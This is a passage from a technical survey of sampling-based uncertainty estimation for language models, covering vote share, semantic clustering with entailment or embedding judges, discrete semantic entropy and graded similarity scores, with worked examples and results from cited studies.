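In the student workshop paper *When Models Hesitate*, Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026) measured ranking on fairly recent models. They drew five samples at temperature 0.7 from GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The 130 prompts were 50 GSM8K problems, 50 multiple-choice questions and 30 instructions, such as writing a sentence without digits. Their score, answer instability, is the entropy of the extracted answers.

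All five samples agreed in 421 of the 520 combinations of model and prompt, and the majority answer was wrong in 9.5% of those. In the other 99, it was wrong 61.6% of the time. A system that answered only when the samples were unanimous would have covered 81.0% of the combinations with 90.5% accuracy, compared with about 81% accuracy if it always answered.

Arana and colleagues report that coverage and accuracy stay the same for every threshold up to 0.5, and take this as a sign that the threshold needs little tuning. The results stay the same because the smallest entropy above zero with five samples is just over 0.50 (a 4–1 split), so every lower threshold accepts only unanimous answers. Raising the threshold to 0.6 also accepts the 4–1 splits, which increases coverage to 94.2% and lowers accuracy to 84.2%. These figures imply that the majority answer was right in a little under half of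 the 4–1 splits, even though its vote share was 0.8.

AUROC ranged from 0.643 for GPT-4o to 0.799 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The sample was small, and the 95% interval for GPT-4o ran from 0.514 to 0.768. By task, AUROC was 0.680 for mathematics, 0.656 for multiple choice and 0.963 for following instructions. The last figure is weak evidence about abstention, because the "answer" there was a program's verdict on whether the text obeyed the instruction. A system with such a program could reject failing texts directly.

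### Multiple-choice questions

Multiple choice removes the problem of wording, since every answer is one of a few letters. It also raises the minimum top share, which is 0.25 with four options, or 0.3 with four options and ten samples. A model that guessed at random would have an average top share of about 0.42 with ten samples. A share of 0.4 is therefore no evidence of knowledge here, though it might be on an open question with thousands of possible answers. A threshold chosen for one format should not be used for the other.

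The order of the options can also create agreement. *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (2023) reports that models favour certain option letters, mainly because they give some letters more probability independently of the options' content. In the extreme case, a model that always chose A would have a vote share of 1.0 on every question.

Changing the order of the options between samples exposes position bias. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) describes a test that asks each question once for every rotation of the options and records the text of the chosen option rather than its letter. With four options, a model that always chose A would pick four different texts, and its vote share would drop to 0.25. The flip rate is the share of questions on which the chosen text changes with the order. The model may still choose the same wrong answer under every order,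 so this test removes agreement that comes from position but not agreement on a mistaken belief.

How much the order of answer options matters depends on the model. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) shuffled the options of 1,037 questions from the US law school admission test. Six large reasoning models, including GPT-5, switched between right and wrong on 0.5% to 6.2% of the questions, while two small ones switched on 25% to 30%. The small models switched about equally often in both directions, which suggests random variation more than a preference for certain positions. On harder science questions, Ding found that part of the agreement in two GPT-4.1 models came from the position of the options.

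Vote share may vary very little across questions when the model is strong. When Ku drew five samples per question, the six large models were unanimous on 89% to 95% of the questions, and when they missed a question, they typically gave the same wrong letter all five times. An operator could not use this score to answer only the safest half of the questions, because nearly all the questions tie at 1.0.

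Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, found a similar problem on 200 radiology questions with four or five options. They tested 34 models, sampled most of them 20 times per question and computed a confidence score from entropy, scaled so that full agreement gives 100%. Without any reference material, confidence averaged 94.9% on correct answers and 86.8% on wrong ones. About 12% of all answers were errors that could plausibly harm a patient, and an abstention threshold of 80% confidence would have let most of them through.

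### Numbers

A numerical answer can be written in many equivalent ways. Arana and colleagues convert 26 and 26.00 to the same value before counting, but this doesn't match 1/3 with 0.33, or 90 minutes with 1.5 hours.

Rounding merges more answers but has an arbitrary boundary. If the system rounds to whole numbers, 41.49 and 41.51 count as different, while 41.51 and 42.49 count as the same. If it instead matches any two numbers within 0.5 of each other, the answers may not form clear groups. For example, 41.4 matches 41.8 and 41.8 matches 42.2, but 41.4 doesn't match 42.2. The precision should depend on the question, because a difference of one is harmless in an estimate of a city's population but makes the year of an Olympic Games wrong.

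### Ties within a question

If two answers have five votes each, both have the top share of 0.5, and the system needs a rule to choose between them. Wang, Xiao and colleagues use a fixed rule so that the same samples always lead to the same answer. The system could also show the greedy answer if the model provides one.

The top share alone doesn't show whether two answers are tied. It is 0.5 when ten votes split evenly between two answers, and also when one answer gets five votes and five others get one each. The gap between the two highest shares is 0 in the first case and 0.4 in the second. In the Olympic example, the gap is 0.3 under exact matching and would be 0.5 if the two Melbourne strings were counted as one answer.

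Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Self-Consistency from Dynamic Distributional Alignment Perspective on Answer Aggregation*, use this gap to adjust the temperature during sampling. They derive a threshold above which the leading answer is probably the model's true favourite:

gap > 1.16 / √n

For ten samples, the threshold for the gap between the two answers' vote shares is 0.37, which is too low. The derivation treats the two vote counts as independent, but a sample counted for one answer can't be counted for the other. If a model gives each of two answers with probability 0.5, the gap in ten samples will exceed 0.37 about 34% of the time. Without the assumption of independence, the same derivation gives a threshold of 1.64 / √n, or 0.52 for ten samples. A gap above 0.52 indicates which answer the model prefers, but that answer may still be wrong.

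### Answers in full sentences

Exact matching fails when the model answers in sentences. "The 1956 Summer Olympics took place in Melbourne" and "Melbourne hosted the Games in 1956" normalise to different strings. Ten correct sentences, each worded differently, would have a top share of 0.1 and a diversity score of 0. Ten sentences that named ten different cities would get the same scores, so the system would abstain in both cases.

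Prompting for only a name, date or number, or extracting the answer from a fixed closing phrase, avoids much of this. Neither method works for questions that need an explanation. Wang, Wei and colleagues restricted self-consistency to problems with a fixed set of answers for this reason, and noted that extending it to open text would need a good way to tell whether two answers agree.

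## Grouping answers by meaning and choosing the judge

A system that compares free-text answers needs a test based on meaning instead of wording. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) proposed a test that many later studies have adopted, which treats two answers as having the same meaning if each entails the other, given the question. One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. The test sorts the samples into meaning clusters, but these clusters depend heavily on the equivalence judge that applies it.

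### Entailment in both directions

For a question q and two answers a and b, the definition is

a and b are equivalent if (q, a) entails (q, b) and (q, b) entails (q, a)

The definition includes the question because a short answer often isn't a statement by itself. For example, the word "Melbourne" alone entails nothing, but as an answer to "Which city hosted the 1956 Summer Olympics?", it means the same as "The 1956 Summer Olympics took place in Melbourne".

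The test must check entailment in both directions because a precise answer entails a vague one, but not the other way around. "Melbourne" and "Sydney" each entail "A city in Australia", so a one-way test would match the vague answer with both.

An entailment judge labels each direction as entailment, contradiction or neutral. Neutral means that the second statement neither follows from the first nor conflicts with it. The strict test requires entailment in both directions, which still leaves room for interpretation. "Melbourne, Australia" entails "Melbourne", but the reverse holds only if the judge treats it as given that Melbourne is in Australia. The calculation below assumes that the judge does.

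### The clustering procedure

Kuhn and colleagues, and later Farquhar and colleagues, build the clusters in one pass through the samples:

1. Put the first sample in a cluster of its own.
2. Compare the next sample with the first member of the oldest cluster, in both directions.
3. If they match, add the sample to that cluster. If not, try the first member of the next cluster.
4. If no cluster matches, start a new one with this sample.
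5. Return to step 2 until no samples are left.

Computer scientists call such a procedure greedy because it never revisits an earlier choice. This use of the word is unrelated to the greedy answer.

Suppose the ten Olympic samples arrive in the order of the table, with "Melbourne" first and "Stockholm" last. The other six Melbourne samples take one comparison each and join the first cluster. The first "Sydney" takes one comparison and starts a second cluster. The second "Sydney" takes two comparisons and joins that cluster. "Stockholm" also takes two and starts a third. After 11 comparisons, the clusters contain 7, 2 and 1 samples. The top share is 0.7, compared with 0.5 under exact matching.

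If "Stockholm" had come first and "Sydney" second, the clusters would be the same, but the procedure would need 23 comparisons, because most samples would be compared with two wrong clusters before the right one. The worst case is ten samples with ten different meanings, which takes 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 comparisons. Each comparison needs up to two calls to an entailment judge, so the maximum is 90 calls.

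The system can reduce this number by skipping the second direction when the first one fails and by judging each distinct string only once. The Olympic samples contain four distinct strings, which take four comparisons in the original order.

### When the order of the samples matters

The procedure compares a new sample only with the first member of each cluster. This assumes that equivalence is transitive, meaning that if a matches b and b matches c, then a matches c. Sameness of meaning has this property, but a judge may still accept the first two matches and reject the third.

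Suppose a judge matches "1998" with "October 1998", and "October 1998" with "1 October 1998", but doesn't match "1998" with "1 October 1998". If "1998" comes first, "October 1998" joins it and "1 October 1998" starts a second cluster. If "October 1998" comes first, both other dates join it in one cluster.

The effect on the vote share can be large. With four samples of "1998", three of "October 1998" and three of "1 October 1998", the results are:

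| First sample | Cluster sizes | Top share |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 7 and 3 | 0.7 |
| October 1998 | 10 | 1.0 |
| 1 October 1998 | 6 and 4 | 0.6 |

Every row uses the same ten answers. A system with a threshold of 0.8 would show an answer only if "October 1998" came first, which it does in 30% of random orders.

Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge that their clusters can depend on the order of the answers, but saw no noticeable problem when they inspected the outputs. The risk is greater with rules that tolerate missing detail. *Anchor and Check* (Chejarla, 2026) specifies a date rule in which a missing month or day matches any value. The answer "2000" then matches both 1 January 2000 and 2 February 2000, which don't match each other.

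There are several ways to remove the dependence on order:

- *Fix the order.* *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) describes a procedure that starts with the most probable answer. With black-box access, a system could start with the most frequent string. The same samples then always give the same clusters.
- *Follow chains of matches.* Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, puts two answers together if any chain of matches connects them. The three dates above then form one cluster in any order, but a long chain can connect answers that have little in common.
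- *Compare everything with one answer.* Chejarla's main method compares each additional answer only with the greedy answer, so it needs no clusters. The result depends on how precise the greedy answer is. If it is just "2000", every date in that year agrees with it.

### Judging by the text alone

Exact matching rarely groups together answers that differ in meaning, so nearly all its errors come from separating answers that mean the same thing. These errors may matter little for short answers, since Cole and colleagues found that a trained equivalence model did not meaningfully improve calibration.

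A softer rule counts the pieces of text that two answers share. Liu splits each answer into pairs of adjacent characters and computes the Jaccard similarity:

J(a, b) = (distinct pairs that occur in both answers) / (distinct pairs that occur in at least one)

Two answers match if J is at least 0.4. "Melbourne" and "Melbourne, Australia" share 8 of 19 pairs, so J is 0.42 and they just match. The rule does worse on sentences. Here are two comparisons with "The 1956 Summer Olympics took place in Melbourne", ignoring capital letters:

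| Other answer | J | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The 1956 Summer Olympics took place in Sydney | 0.78 | Same |
| Melbourne hosted the Games in 1956 | 0.36 | Different |

Both verdicts are wrong. Most of the text in the first pair repeats the question, and this repetition outweighs the one word that matters.

### Entailment models

The usual entailment judge is DeBERTa, a small Microsoft language model trained further on sentence pairs labeled as entailment, contradiction or neutral. The system adds the question to both answers, has the model label the pair, then swaps the answers and repeats. *BEACON* (2026) instead uses the model's probabilities and merges two answers if the probability of entailment is at least 0.5 in both directions. Raising this cutoff makes the judge stricter.

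These models can run on the operator's own hardware. Kuhn and colleagues note that one comparison took less time than generating a single token with the much larger model being tested. The typical error is to put answers that agree on the main point but differ in detail in separate groups.

### Embedding distance

An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, so that texts with related content get similar lists. The system measures how similar two lists are, usually by the cosine of the angle between them, and groups the two answers together if the similarity is above a cutoff. Ten answers need only ten passes through the embedding model, and comparing the lists afterward takes only simple arithmetic.

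Grouping answers by embedding similarity can put related answers together even when their meanings differ. Melbourne and Sydney are both large Australian cities, so the embeddings of their names may well be close. The similarity cutoff also has no natural value, and one that works for city names may work badly for sentences.

Embeddings can still work well. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) compared uncertainty scores on 20 model-dataset combinations and found that clusters from embeddings performed comparably to those from DeBERTa, and often better. The overall ranking uses win rates, which show how often one method had the higher AUROC but not by how much.

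### A language model as judge

A general-purpose language model can also compare two answers. For sentence-length answers, Farquhar and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the question and both answers and asked whether the first answer entails the second. They chose this judge because it agreed well with human raters and worked well for detecting confabulations.

*Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* describes a simpler prompt, a yes-or-no question about whether the two responses give the same answer to the question. This takes one call per comparison instead of two. It may also tolerate irrelevant detail better, because strict entailment requires every detail in one response to follow from the other.

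A language model acting as the judge can use background knowledge, such as the fact that Melbourne is in Australia, and an operator can tell it which differences matter. It usually needs more compute than any other judge. Ten short answers can require up to 90 extra calls, which may take more compute than generating the answers. A smaller model than the one under test can be the judge.

### How often judges agree with people

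McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) compared three kinds of judge with a human annotator in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*. They used GPT-4 Turbo to help write 131 questions with more than one right answer, such as "Name a continent on Earth". GPT-4o-mini answered each question 100 times, and the annotator grouped the answers by meaning. The table shows how often each judge agreed with the annotator on whether two answers had the same meaning, counting only questions whose answers had more than one meaning. For embeddings, the radius is the largest cosine distance at which two answers count as neighbours.

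| Judge | Agreement on pairs |
|---|---|
| Entailment model (DeBERTa-v3) | 0.85 |
| Language model (GPT-4o-mini) | 0.84 |
| Embeddings, radius 0.05 or 0.075 | 0.82 |
| Embeddings, radius 0.10 | 0.79 |
| Embeddings, radius 0.15 | 0.66 |
| Embeddings, no fixed radius | 0.69 |

The small entailment model did as well as GPT-4o-mini, and embeddings came close if the radius was small, though 0.15 was evidently too large. McCabe and colleagues ran the entailment model without the question, which departs from the definition but did no obvious harm here.

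Other checks of DeBERTa found higher agreement. Kuhn and colleagues labelled 300 cases from each of two datasets by hand. DeBERTa was right on 92.7% of the cases from TriviaQA and about 95% of those from CoQA, a set of questions about short passages. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) reports a clustering accuracy of 94% on 100 Natural Questions items with ten answers each. Claude 4.5 checked those clusters and people then reviewed its verdicts, so the human judgements weren't independent.

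Even a small error rate in the judge can change the clusters. The Olympic example requires four comparisons between distinct strings. If its errors were independent, a judge that is right 92.7% of the time would get all four right only about 74% of the time.

Judges are also less reliable when the answers don't make sense. When Kuhn and colleagues raised the temperature to 1.5, many answers became meaningless combinations of words from the passage, and the judge was right in only 61 of 100 cases.

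### Dates, long answers and code

How strictly the judge should compare answers depends on the question. For example, Farquhar and colleagues asked Llama 2 Chat 70B when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. The model answered "1 October 1998", and the reference answer was 1998. Some of the other samples gave the full date and some only the year. The judge put these in separate clusters, so the method flagged a correct answer as a confabulation. Separating them would make sense only if the user needed the exact day.

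For their experiment on biographies, Farquhar and colleagues used a looser rule with DeBERTa because DeBERTa missed more true matches than GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. Two answers matched if at least one entailed the other and neither contradicted the other. This rule merges "1998" with "1 October 1998", as the BSkyB question requires. It also merges "1998" with "2 October 1998", but it doesn't merge the two full dates with each other. The rule therefore isn't transitive, and the clusters can again depend on the order of the answers. It is simpler to ask for a particular level of detail, with a question such as "In which year…?", so that the samples have the same precision.

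Strict entailment works less well on long answers, because two long answers rarely contain exactly the same details. In Liu's example, "What happens if you eat watermelon seeds?", all ten samples explained in different words that the seeds pass harmlessly through the body. On 30 questions where embeddings put all ten samples in one cluster, DeBERTa found entailment in both directions for only 19% of pairs. Liu attributes the gap to the strictness of entailment, and the examples support this, but some of the embedding clusters may also have been too broad.

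Character overlap has a similar problem with long answers. When Liu raised the length limit for answers to 50 questions from 40 to 200 tokens, the average number of clusters rose from 3.0 to 8.3. Longer answers may contain more real disagreement, but they also share a smaller proportion of their text even when they agree. Comparing claims separately is better for long answers that contain several.

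Code and formal logic allow a much more reliable judge. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*, had models translate descriptions of programming tasks into logical formulas. A program called a solver can prove that two formulas accept exactly the same inputs and outputs, even when they are written differently.

This removes errors caused by wording but not errors in the answers. One task was to find the last position in a list where a number is smaller than the one before it, or to return −1 if there is none. An exact judge grouped equivalent formulas from 30 samples. The largest group had eight members and was wrong because it allowed −1 even when such a position existed. The correct group had five.

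### How far the judge changes the result

Liu applied several judges to answers that Qwen3-14B, a post-trained model, gave to TruthfulQA questions. The model answered each question ten times at temperature 1, and the uncertainty score was the entropy of the clusters.

| Judge | Questions | All samples in one cluster | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character overlap | 790 | 40% | 0.548 |
| Embeddings, cutoff 0.85 | 790 | 79% | 0.542 |
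| Character overlap | 200 | 28.5% | 0.472 |
| DeBERTa, 435 million parameters | 200 | 9.0% | 0.511 |
| DeBERTa, 184 million parameters | 200 | 6.0% | 0.512 |
| DeBERTa, 70 million parameters | 200 | 6.5% | 0.501 |

The choice of judge strongly affected the number of clusters. A system that answered only when all ten samples formed one cluster would have answered 40% of the 790 questions if the judge used character overlap and 79% if it used embeddings. An operator who changes the judge therefore has to choose the threshold again.

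The effect on ranking was much smaller, and no judge did much better than guessing. The 95% intervals for the entailment models ran from about 0.40 to 0.60, so 200 questions were too few to show which judge was best. A larger entailment model made no clear difference. No judge can detect disagreement if the model repeats the same misconception in every sample, a particular risk on TruthfulQA.

The percentages for embeddings may be unreliable. Liu reports that the share of questions whose answers formed a single cluster rose from 60% to 92% as the similarity cutoff rose from 0.80 to 0.90. A higher cutoff makes it harder for answers to match, so the share should have fallen. The share also depended on the embedding model, with two models giving 78% and 92% on the same 50 questions at the same cutoff.

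The questions and the model under test can matter more than the judge. The reported AUROCs for SINdex, an embedding method from 2025, were 0.82 to 0.94 on TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SQuAD with Llama 2 and Mistral models. Liu's version scored 0.451 on 200 TruthfulQA questions with Qwen3-14B.

### Needless abstention and hidden disagreement

A judge that is too strict splits answers that mean the same thing, which lowers the vote share and makes the system abstain needlessly. Suppose the threshold is 0.6 and ten answers form clusters of 7, 2 and 1. The largest cluster, "Melbourne", has a share of 0.7, so the system shows it. If the judge separates "Melbourne, Australia" from "Melbourne", the top share falls to 0.5 and the system withholds a correct answer.

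A judge that is too lenient merges different answers and hides disagreement. If a model answered "Melbourne" five times and "Sydney" five times, a judge that merged the two would produce a vote share of 1.0, and the system would show one of the cities with full confidence.

An error that affects all questions equally does little harm, because the operator can move the threshold. This may help explain why, in *Measuring large language model uncertainty in women's health using semantic entropy*, clustering succeeded on only 30% of questions but the entropy still scored 0.97, where 1 is perfect, at separating reliable from unreliable answers in a check by experts. Errors do more harm when the judge's strictness varies with the type of question. If a judge splits dates and long answers more often than names, the system will abstain more on those questions even when the model answers them equally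 well.

Whether splits or merges matter more depends on how harmful a wrong answer is, so an operator should measure the two separately. The judge's overall accuracy doesn't show which error is more common. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* measures the share of questions on which one cluster contains both a right and a wrong answer. This counts the most harmful merges, but it requires reference answers.

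The same work also builds a strict and a lenient grouping of each set of answers. Several variants of a model each estimate the probability that two answers match. The strict grouping uses the lowest estimate for each pair, and the lenient one uses the highest. A system could compute the vote share under both groupings and answer only if both shares are above the threshold.

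## Discrete semantic entropy and the count of distinct meanings

Once a judge has sorted the samples into meaning clusters, the system needs a single number to compare with its threshold. The vote share of the largest cluster is one option, but it doesn't reflect how the remaining samples are divided. Semantic entropy reflects the whole division, and the count of distinct meanings is the number of clusters.

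### Semantic entropy with token probabilities

The probability of a meaning c is again the total probability of all the texts that express it. Farquhar and colleagues define semantic entropy (SE) as the entropy of those probabilities:

SE = −Σ P(c | question) ln P(c | question), over every meaning c

In practice, the calculation uses only the sampled texts. It adds up the probabilities of the texts in each cluster, then divides each sum by the total for all clusters so that the results add up to 1.

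In the Olympic example, the model writes "Melbourne" with probability 0.49 and "Melbourne, Australia" with probability 0.20. Suppose it always stops after "Sydney" or "Stockholm", so that those answers have probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1. Dividing each of the three clusters' probabilities by their total gives 0.697, 0.202 and 0.101, and the semantic entropy is 0.81.

Farquhar and colleagues also adjust for length. A long text has a low probability because that probability is the product of many token probabilities, so the adjustment averages the logarithms of the token probabilities instead of adding them. "Melbourne, Australia" then gets the cube root of 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.95, which is 0.58, and "Melbourne" gets the square root of 0.7 × 0.7, which is 0.7. These add up to 1.28, and probabilities can't total more than 1, so the division by the total is essential. Farquhar and colleagues say this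 adjustment has had some success in experiments but has little theoretical justification.

### The discrete form

With black-box access, the system has no token probabilities. Discrete semantic entropy (DSE) replaces the probability of each meaning with its share of the samples:

DSE = −Σ (n_k / n) ln (n_k / n), over every cluster k

Here n_k is the number of samples in cluster k and n is the total number of samples. For the clusters of 7, 2 and 1:

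−0.7 ln 0.7 − 0.2 ln 0.2 − 0.1 ln 0.1 = 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80

The same formula gives 1.22 for the raw strings, which split 5, 2, 2 and 1. The extra 0.42 comes entirely from the two ways of writing Melbourne.

Discrete semantic entropy loses little by ignoring token probabilities. McCabe and colleagues compared cluster probabilities based on counts with those based on token probabilities, using real answers, and found them nearly identical on average. Token probabilities help mainly when a very rare answer turns up by chance. If "Stockholm" had a true probability of 0.001 but appeared once in ten samples, the discrete form would give it a weight of 0.1, while the token probabilities would give it almost none. Neither form accounts for meanings that never appear in the samples, so both tend to underestimate entropy when there are few samples.

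Entropy is 0 when all n samples agree and reaches its maximum, ln n, when they all differ. For ten samples the maximum is 2.30. Raising e to the power of the entropy gives the number of equally common meanings that would produce the same value. The Olympic answers have an entropy of 0.80, which corresponds to about 2.2 meanings, so they are slightly more spread out than an even split between two cities.

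The value also depends on the base of the logarithm. *Hallucination Filtering in Radiology Vision-Language Models Using Discrete Semantic Entropy* (2025) uses base 10 with 15 samples, which gives a maximum of 1.18, and tests thresholds of 0.6 and 0.3. The entropy of the Olympic example is 0.35 in base 10, so a system with a threshold of 0.6 would answer. With natural logarithms, the entropy of the same samples would be 0.80, and a system with the same threshold would abstain.

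### Counting the meanings

Kuhn and colleagues were the first to use the number of clusters as a score, which many later works call NumSets or NumSet. *Generating with Confidence* (Lin, Trivedi and Sun, 2023) illustrates it with the question "What city was Zeus the patron god of?" The answers "Olympia", "Zeus was the patron god of Olympia, Greece" and "Corinth" express two distinct meanings between them, so the count is 2. The Olympic samples have a count of 3.

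The count of distinct meanings doesn't depend on how many samples are in each cluster, so ten samples that split 9–1 have the same count as ten that split 5–5. The count is also sensitive to errors by the judge. If ten samples agree but the judge wrongly separates one of them, the count doubles from 1 to 2, while the top share only falls from 1.0 to 0.9.

### When the scores disagree

The three scores can put questions in a different order:

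| Split of ten samples | Top share | Entropy | Meanings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9–1 | 0.9 | 0.33 | 2 |
| 8–1–1 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 3 |
| 7–2–1 | 0.7 | 0.80 | 3 |
| 7–1–1–1 | 0.7 | 0.94 | 4 |
| 6–4 | 0.6 | 0.67 | 2 |
| 5–5 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 2 |

The 7–1–1–1 split is more certain than the 6–4 split by top share, but less certain by entropy and by the count. Top share depends only on the size of the largest cluster. Entropy is lower when the largest cluster is large, but higher when the remaining answers are scattered over many meanings. By the count, certainty depends only on how few meanings there are.

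One formula covers all three. The Rényi entropy of order α is

ln(Σ p_k^α) / (1 − α)

where p_k is the share of cluster k. At order 0 it is the logarithm of the count, as the order approaches 1 it becomes ordinary entropy, and as the order grows without limit it approaches −ln of the top share. A higher order gives rare answers less influence. At order 2 the 6–4 and 7–1–1–1 splits tie exactly.

In *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, Li and Du (2026) tried Rényi entropy orders from 0.2 to 10 on answers from a one-billion-parameter Llama model. Order 2 gave the best AUROC on all four question sets. They used overlapping clusters, so the result may not hold for non-overlapping ones.

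The scores often agree, however. If all ten samples have the same meaning, each score takes its most confident value, so changing the formula can't separate right answers from wrong ones in that group. If there are exactly two meanings, top share and entropy rank the questions in the same order. Entropy produces fewer ties overall, because ten samples can give 39 different entropies but only ten different top shares or counts.

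### Which score suits a single answer

A system that shows one answer needs an estimate of how likely that answer is to be right. If the model is calibrated, the share of samples that give that answer estimates this directly, whether or not the other samples agree with each other. The leading answer in a 7–1–1–1 split is then right 70% of the time, compared with 60% for a 6–4 split, so the system should favor answering in the first case even though its entropy is higher.

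Lin, Trivedi and Sun distinguish uncertainty, which belongs to a question, from confidence, which belongs to a particular answer. Entropy and the count measure uncertainty. If the system showed "Sydney" in the Olympic example, the entropy would still be 0.80, but the share of samples that match the displayed answer would drop from 0.7 to 0.2.

In their experiments, scores for particular answers usually predicted correctness better than scores for whole questions. Part of this advantage comes from the test, which graded each sample separately. A score for the whole question can't distinguish a right sample from a wrong one to the same question. A system that always shows the most common answer would gain less from scoring particular answers.

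The argument for the vote share is also weaker for an overconfident model, because several unrelated alternatives might be a sign of guessing that the top share doesn't reflect. Entropy could then rank the questions better, but this would have to be tested on graded answers. For a system that shows one answer, the share of that answer's cluster is the natural starting point. Entropy is more suitable for finding questions that a model answers inconsistently, whichever answer it shows.

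### The founding test

Farquhar and colleagues provided the evidence that made semantic entropy well known. They tested six chat models released in 2023, all far weaker than current ones: Llama 2 Chat (7, 13 and 70 billion parameters), Falcon Instruct (7 and 40 billion) and Mistral Instruct (7 billion). Each model answered 400 test questions from each of five sets, making 30 combinations of model and task. The sets were TriviaQA, SQuAD (questions about Wikipedia passages), BioASQ (biomedicine), NQ-Open (Google searches) and SVAMP (elementary word problems).

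The researchers withheld the accompanying passages, because the models made too few errors with them. They asked for one brief sentence, drew ten samples at temperature 1 and used GPT-3.5 as the equivalence judge. One further answer, drawn at temperature 0.1, was the answer they graded. The mean AUROCs were:

| Score | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.698 |
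| Naive entropy, which ignores meaning | 0.691 |
| Classifier trained on hidden states | 0.687 |

The discrete form performed about as well as the version that uses token probabilities. Results for semantic entropy were also steady across model families and sizes, between 0.78 and 0.81.

Naive entropy uses the probabilities of whole texts and treats every wording as a separate answer. When Llama 2 Chat 70B said in several ways that refineries and power plants belong to the industrial sector of construction, naive entropy flagged a confabulation. Semantic entropy didn't, because the judge put all the sentences in one cluster.

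The other two methods used graded answers, which semantic entropy does not need. The prompt that asked the model to check its answer included up to 20 graded examples, and the classifier learned from graded answers to similar questions. The classifier did worse when its training questions came from a different set than the test questions. Asking the model to check its answer seemed to work better with larger models, so this method might trail semantic entropy by less today.

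This test is stronger evidence for grouping answers by meaning than for using entropy in particular. It did not include the number of meaning clusters or the share of answers in the largest one, so we can't tell whether either of these simpler scores would have done as well.

*Beyond Semantic Entropy* (Nguyen, Payani and Mirzasoleiman, 2025) later compared the count with discrete semantic entropy on the same five kinds of question, using six models with up to about 13 billion parameters. For each model, the two measures had average AUROCs between 0.78 and 0.82 that differed by at most 0.01, so taking the sizes of the clusters into account, rather than just their number, made almost no difference on these questions.

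The count can also do little better than random rejection. Lin, Trivedi and Sun drew 20 answers per question from GPT-3.5 Turbo and measured the area under the accuracy-rejection curve on a scale of 0 to 100. On CoQA, where the model answers questions about a passage, the count scored 80.7 and random rejection scored 79.8. Measures that used degrees of similarity instead of clusters reached about 89.

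### Similarity by degree

Clustering reduces every comparison to a yes or a no, which discards how close two different answers are. *Kernel Language Entropy* (Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which semantic entropy separates "apple" from "granny smith" as completely as from "house". Clustering also discards the judge's uncertainty, because an entailment probability just above the cutoff counts the same as one near 1.

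The loss is greatest when each of the n samples has its own cluster. Discrete semantic entropy is then always ln n, so it can't rank such questions against each other. Longer answers make this more likely. For Llama 3.1 8B on SQuAD, Nguyen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.83 between average answer length and the number of clusters.

Graded scores combine the similarities between pairs of answers directly, without first grouping the answers into clusters. The simplest is an answer's average similarity to all the samples, including itself, which Lin, Trivedi and Sun use as a confidence score. If similarity is 1 within a cluster and 0 between clusters, this average equals the vote share of the answer's cluster, which is 0.7 for "Melbourne". The average therefore extends the vote share to partial matches.

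Their spectral count does the same for the number of meanings:

1. For each pair of answers i and j, average the entailment probabilities in the two directions to get a similarity w_ij between 0 and 1.
2. For each answer i, add up its similarities to all the answers, including itself, to get d_i.
3. Divide each w_ij by √(d_i × d_j).
4. Find the eigenvalues of the resulting matrix, which are numbers that summarise its structure, and add up the positive ones.

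If the similarities form perfect clusters, each cluster contributes one eigenvalue of 1 and the rest are 0, so the sum is the ordinary count. Suppose instead that the judge gives "Melbourne" and "Melbourne, Australia" a similarity of 0.5, and different cities a similarity of 0. The spectral count is then 3.28, between the 3 meanings counted if the two strings are merged and the 4 counted if they are separated.

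Kernel language entropy applies the same idea to entropy. It starts with a graph in which stronger connections join more similar answers. In the version that Nikitin and colleagues recommend, similarity spreads along these connections like heat, so two answers can count as close because both are close to a third. A setting called t controls how far it spreads. The result is a matrix of similarities called a kernel. The method scales this matrix so that its eigenvalues λ sum to 1, and then computes their entropy:

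KLE = −Σ λ ln λ

If the kernel gave the two Melbourne strings a similarity of 0.5 and different cities a similarity of 0, the eigenvalues would be 0.57, 0.20, 0.13 and 0.10, and the entropy would be 1.14. This is between the two earlier values of discrete semantic entropy, 0.80 with the strings merged and 1.22 with them separated. Nikitin and colleagues prove that a suitable kernel reproduces semantic entropy exactly for any set of clusters.

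Nguyen and colleagues avoid eigenvalues. Their semantic nearest-neighbour entropy (SNNE) is

SNNE = −(1/n) Σ_i ln Σ_j exp(f(a_i, a_j) / τ)

where f is the similarity of two answers and τ, here, is a scale setting. For each answer, the inner sum is large if other answers are close to it. The minus sign then makes the score low when most answers have close neighbours. With ten samples, τ = 1 and similarities from 0 to 1, the score runs from −3.30 when all answers are identical to −2.46 when they have nothing in common. With a suitable f, this score also becomes discrete semantic entropy.

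### The cost of extra settings

Graded scores usually need a similarity for every pair of answers. Ten samples make 45 pairs, but the clustering procedure needed only 11 comparisons for the Olympic answers. The matrix calculations take very little time compared with running the language model and the judge.

The larger drawback is the number of choices an operator has to make. Kernel language entropy requires choosing a kernel, its settings and how much a neutral verdict from the judge counts towards similarity. SNNE needs a similarity function and a scale. Li and Du's method needs a number of communities, a Rényi order, a weight for combining two kinds of similarity and a setting for how sharply the communities divide. *Mind the Unseen Mass* (2026), which builds on the corrected count of McCabe and colleagues, has three settings, which it fixes in its experiments using separate development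 data.

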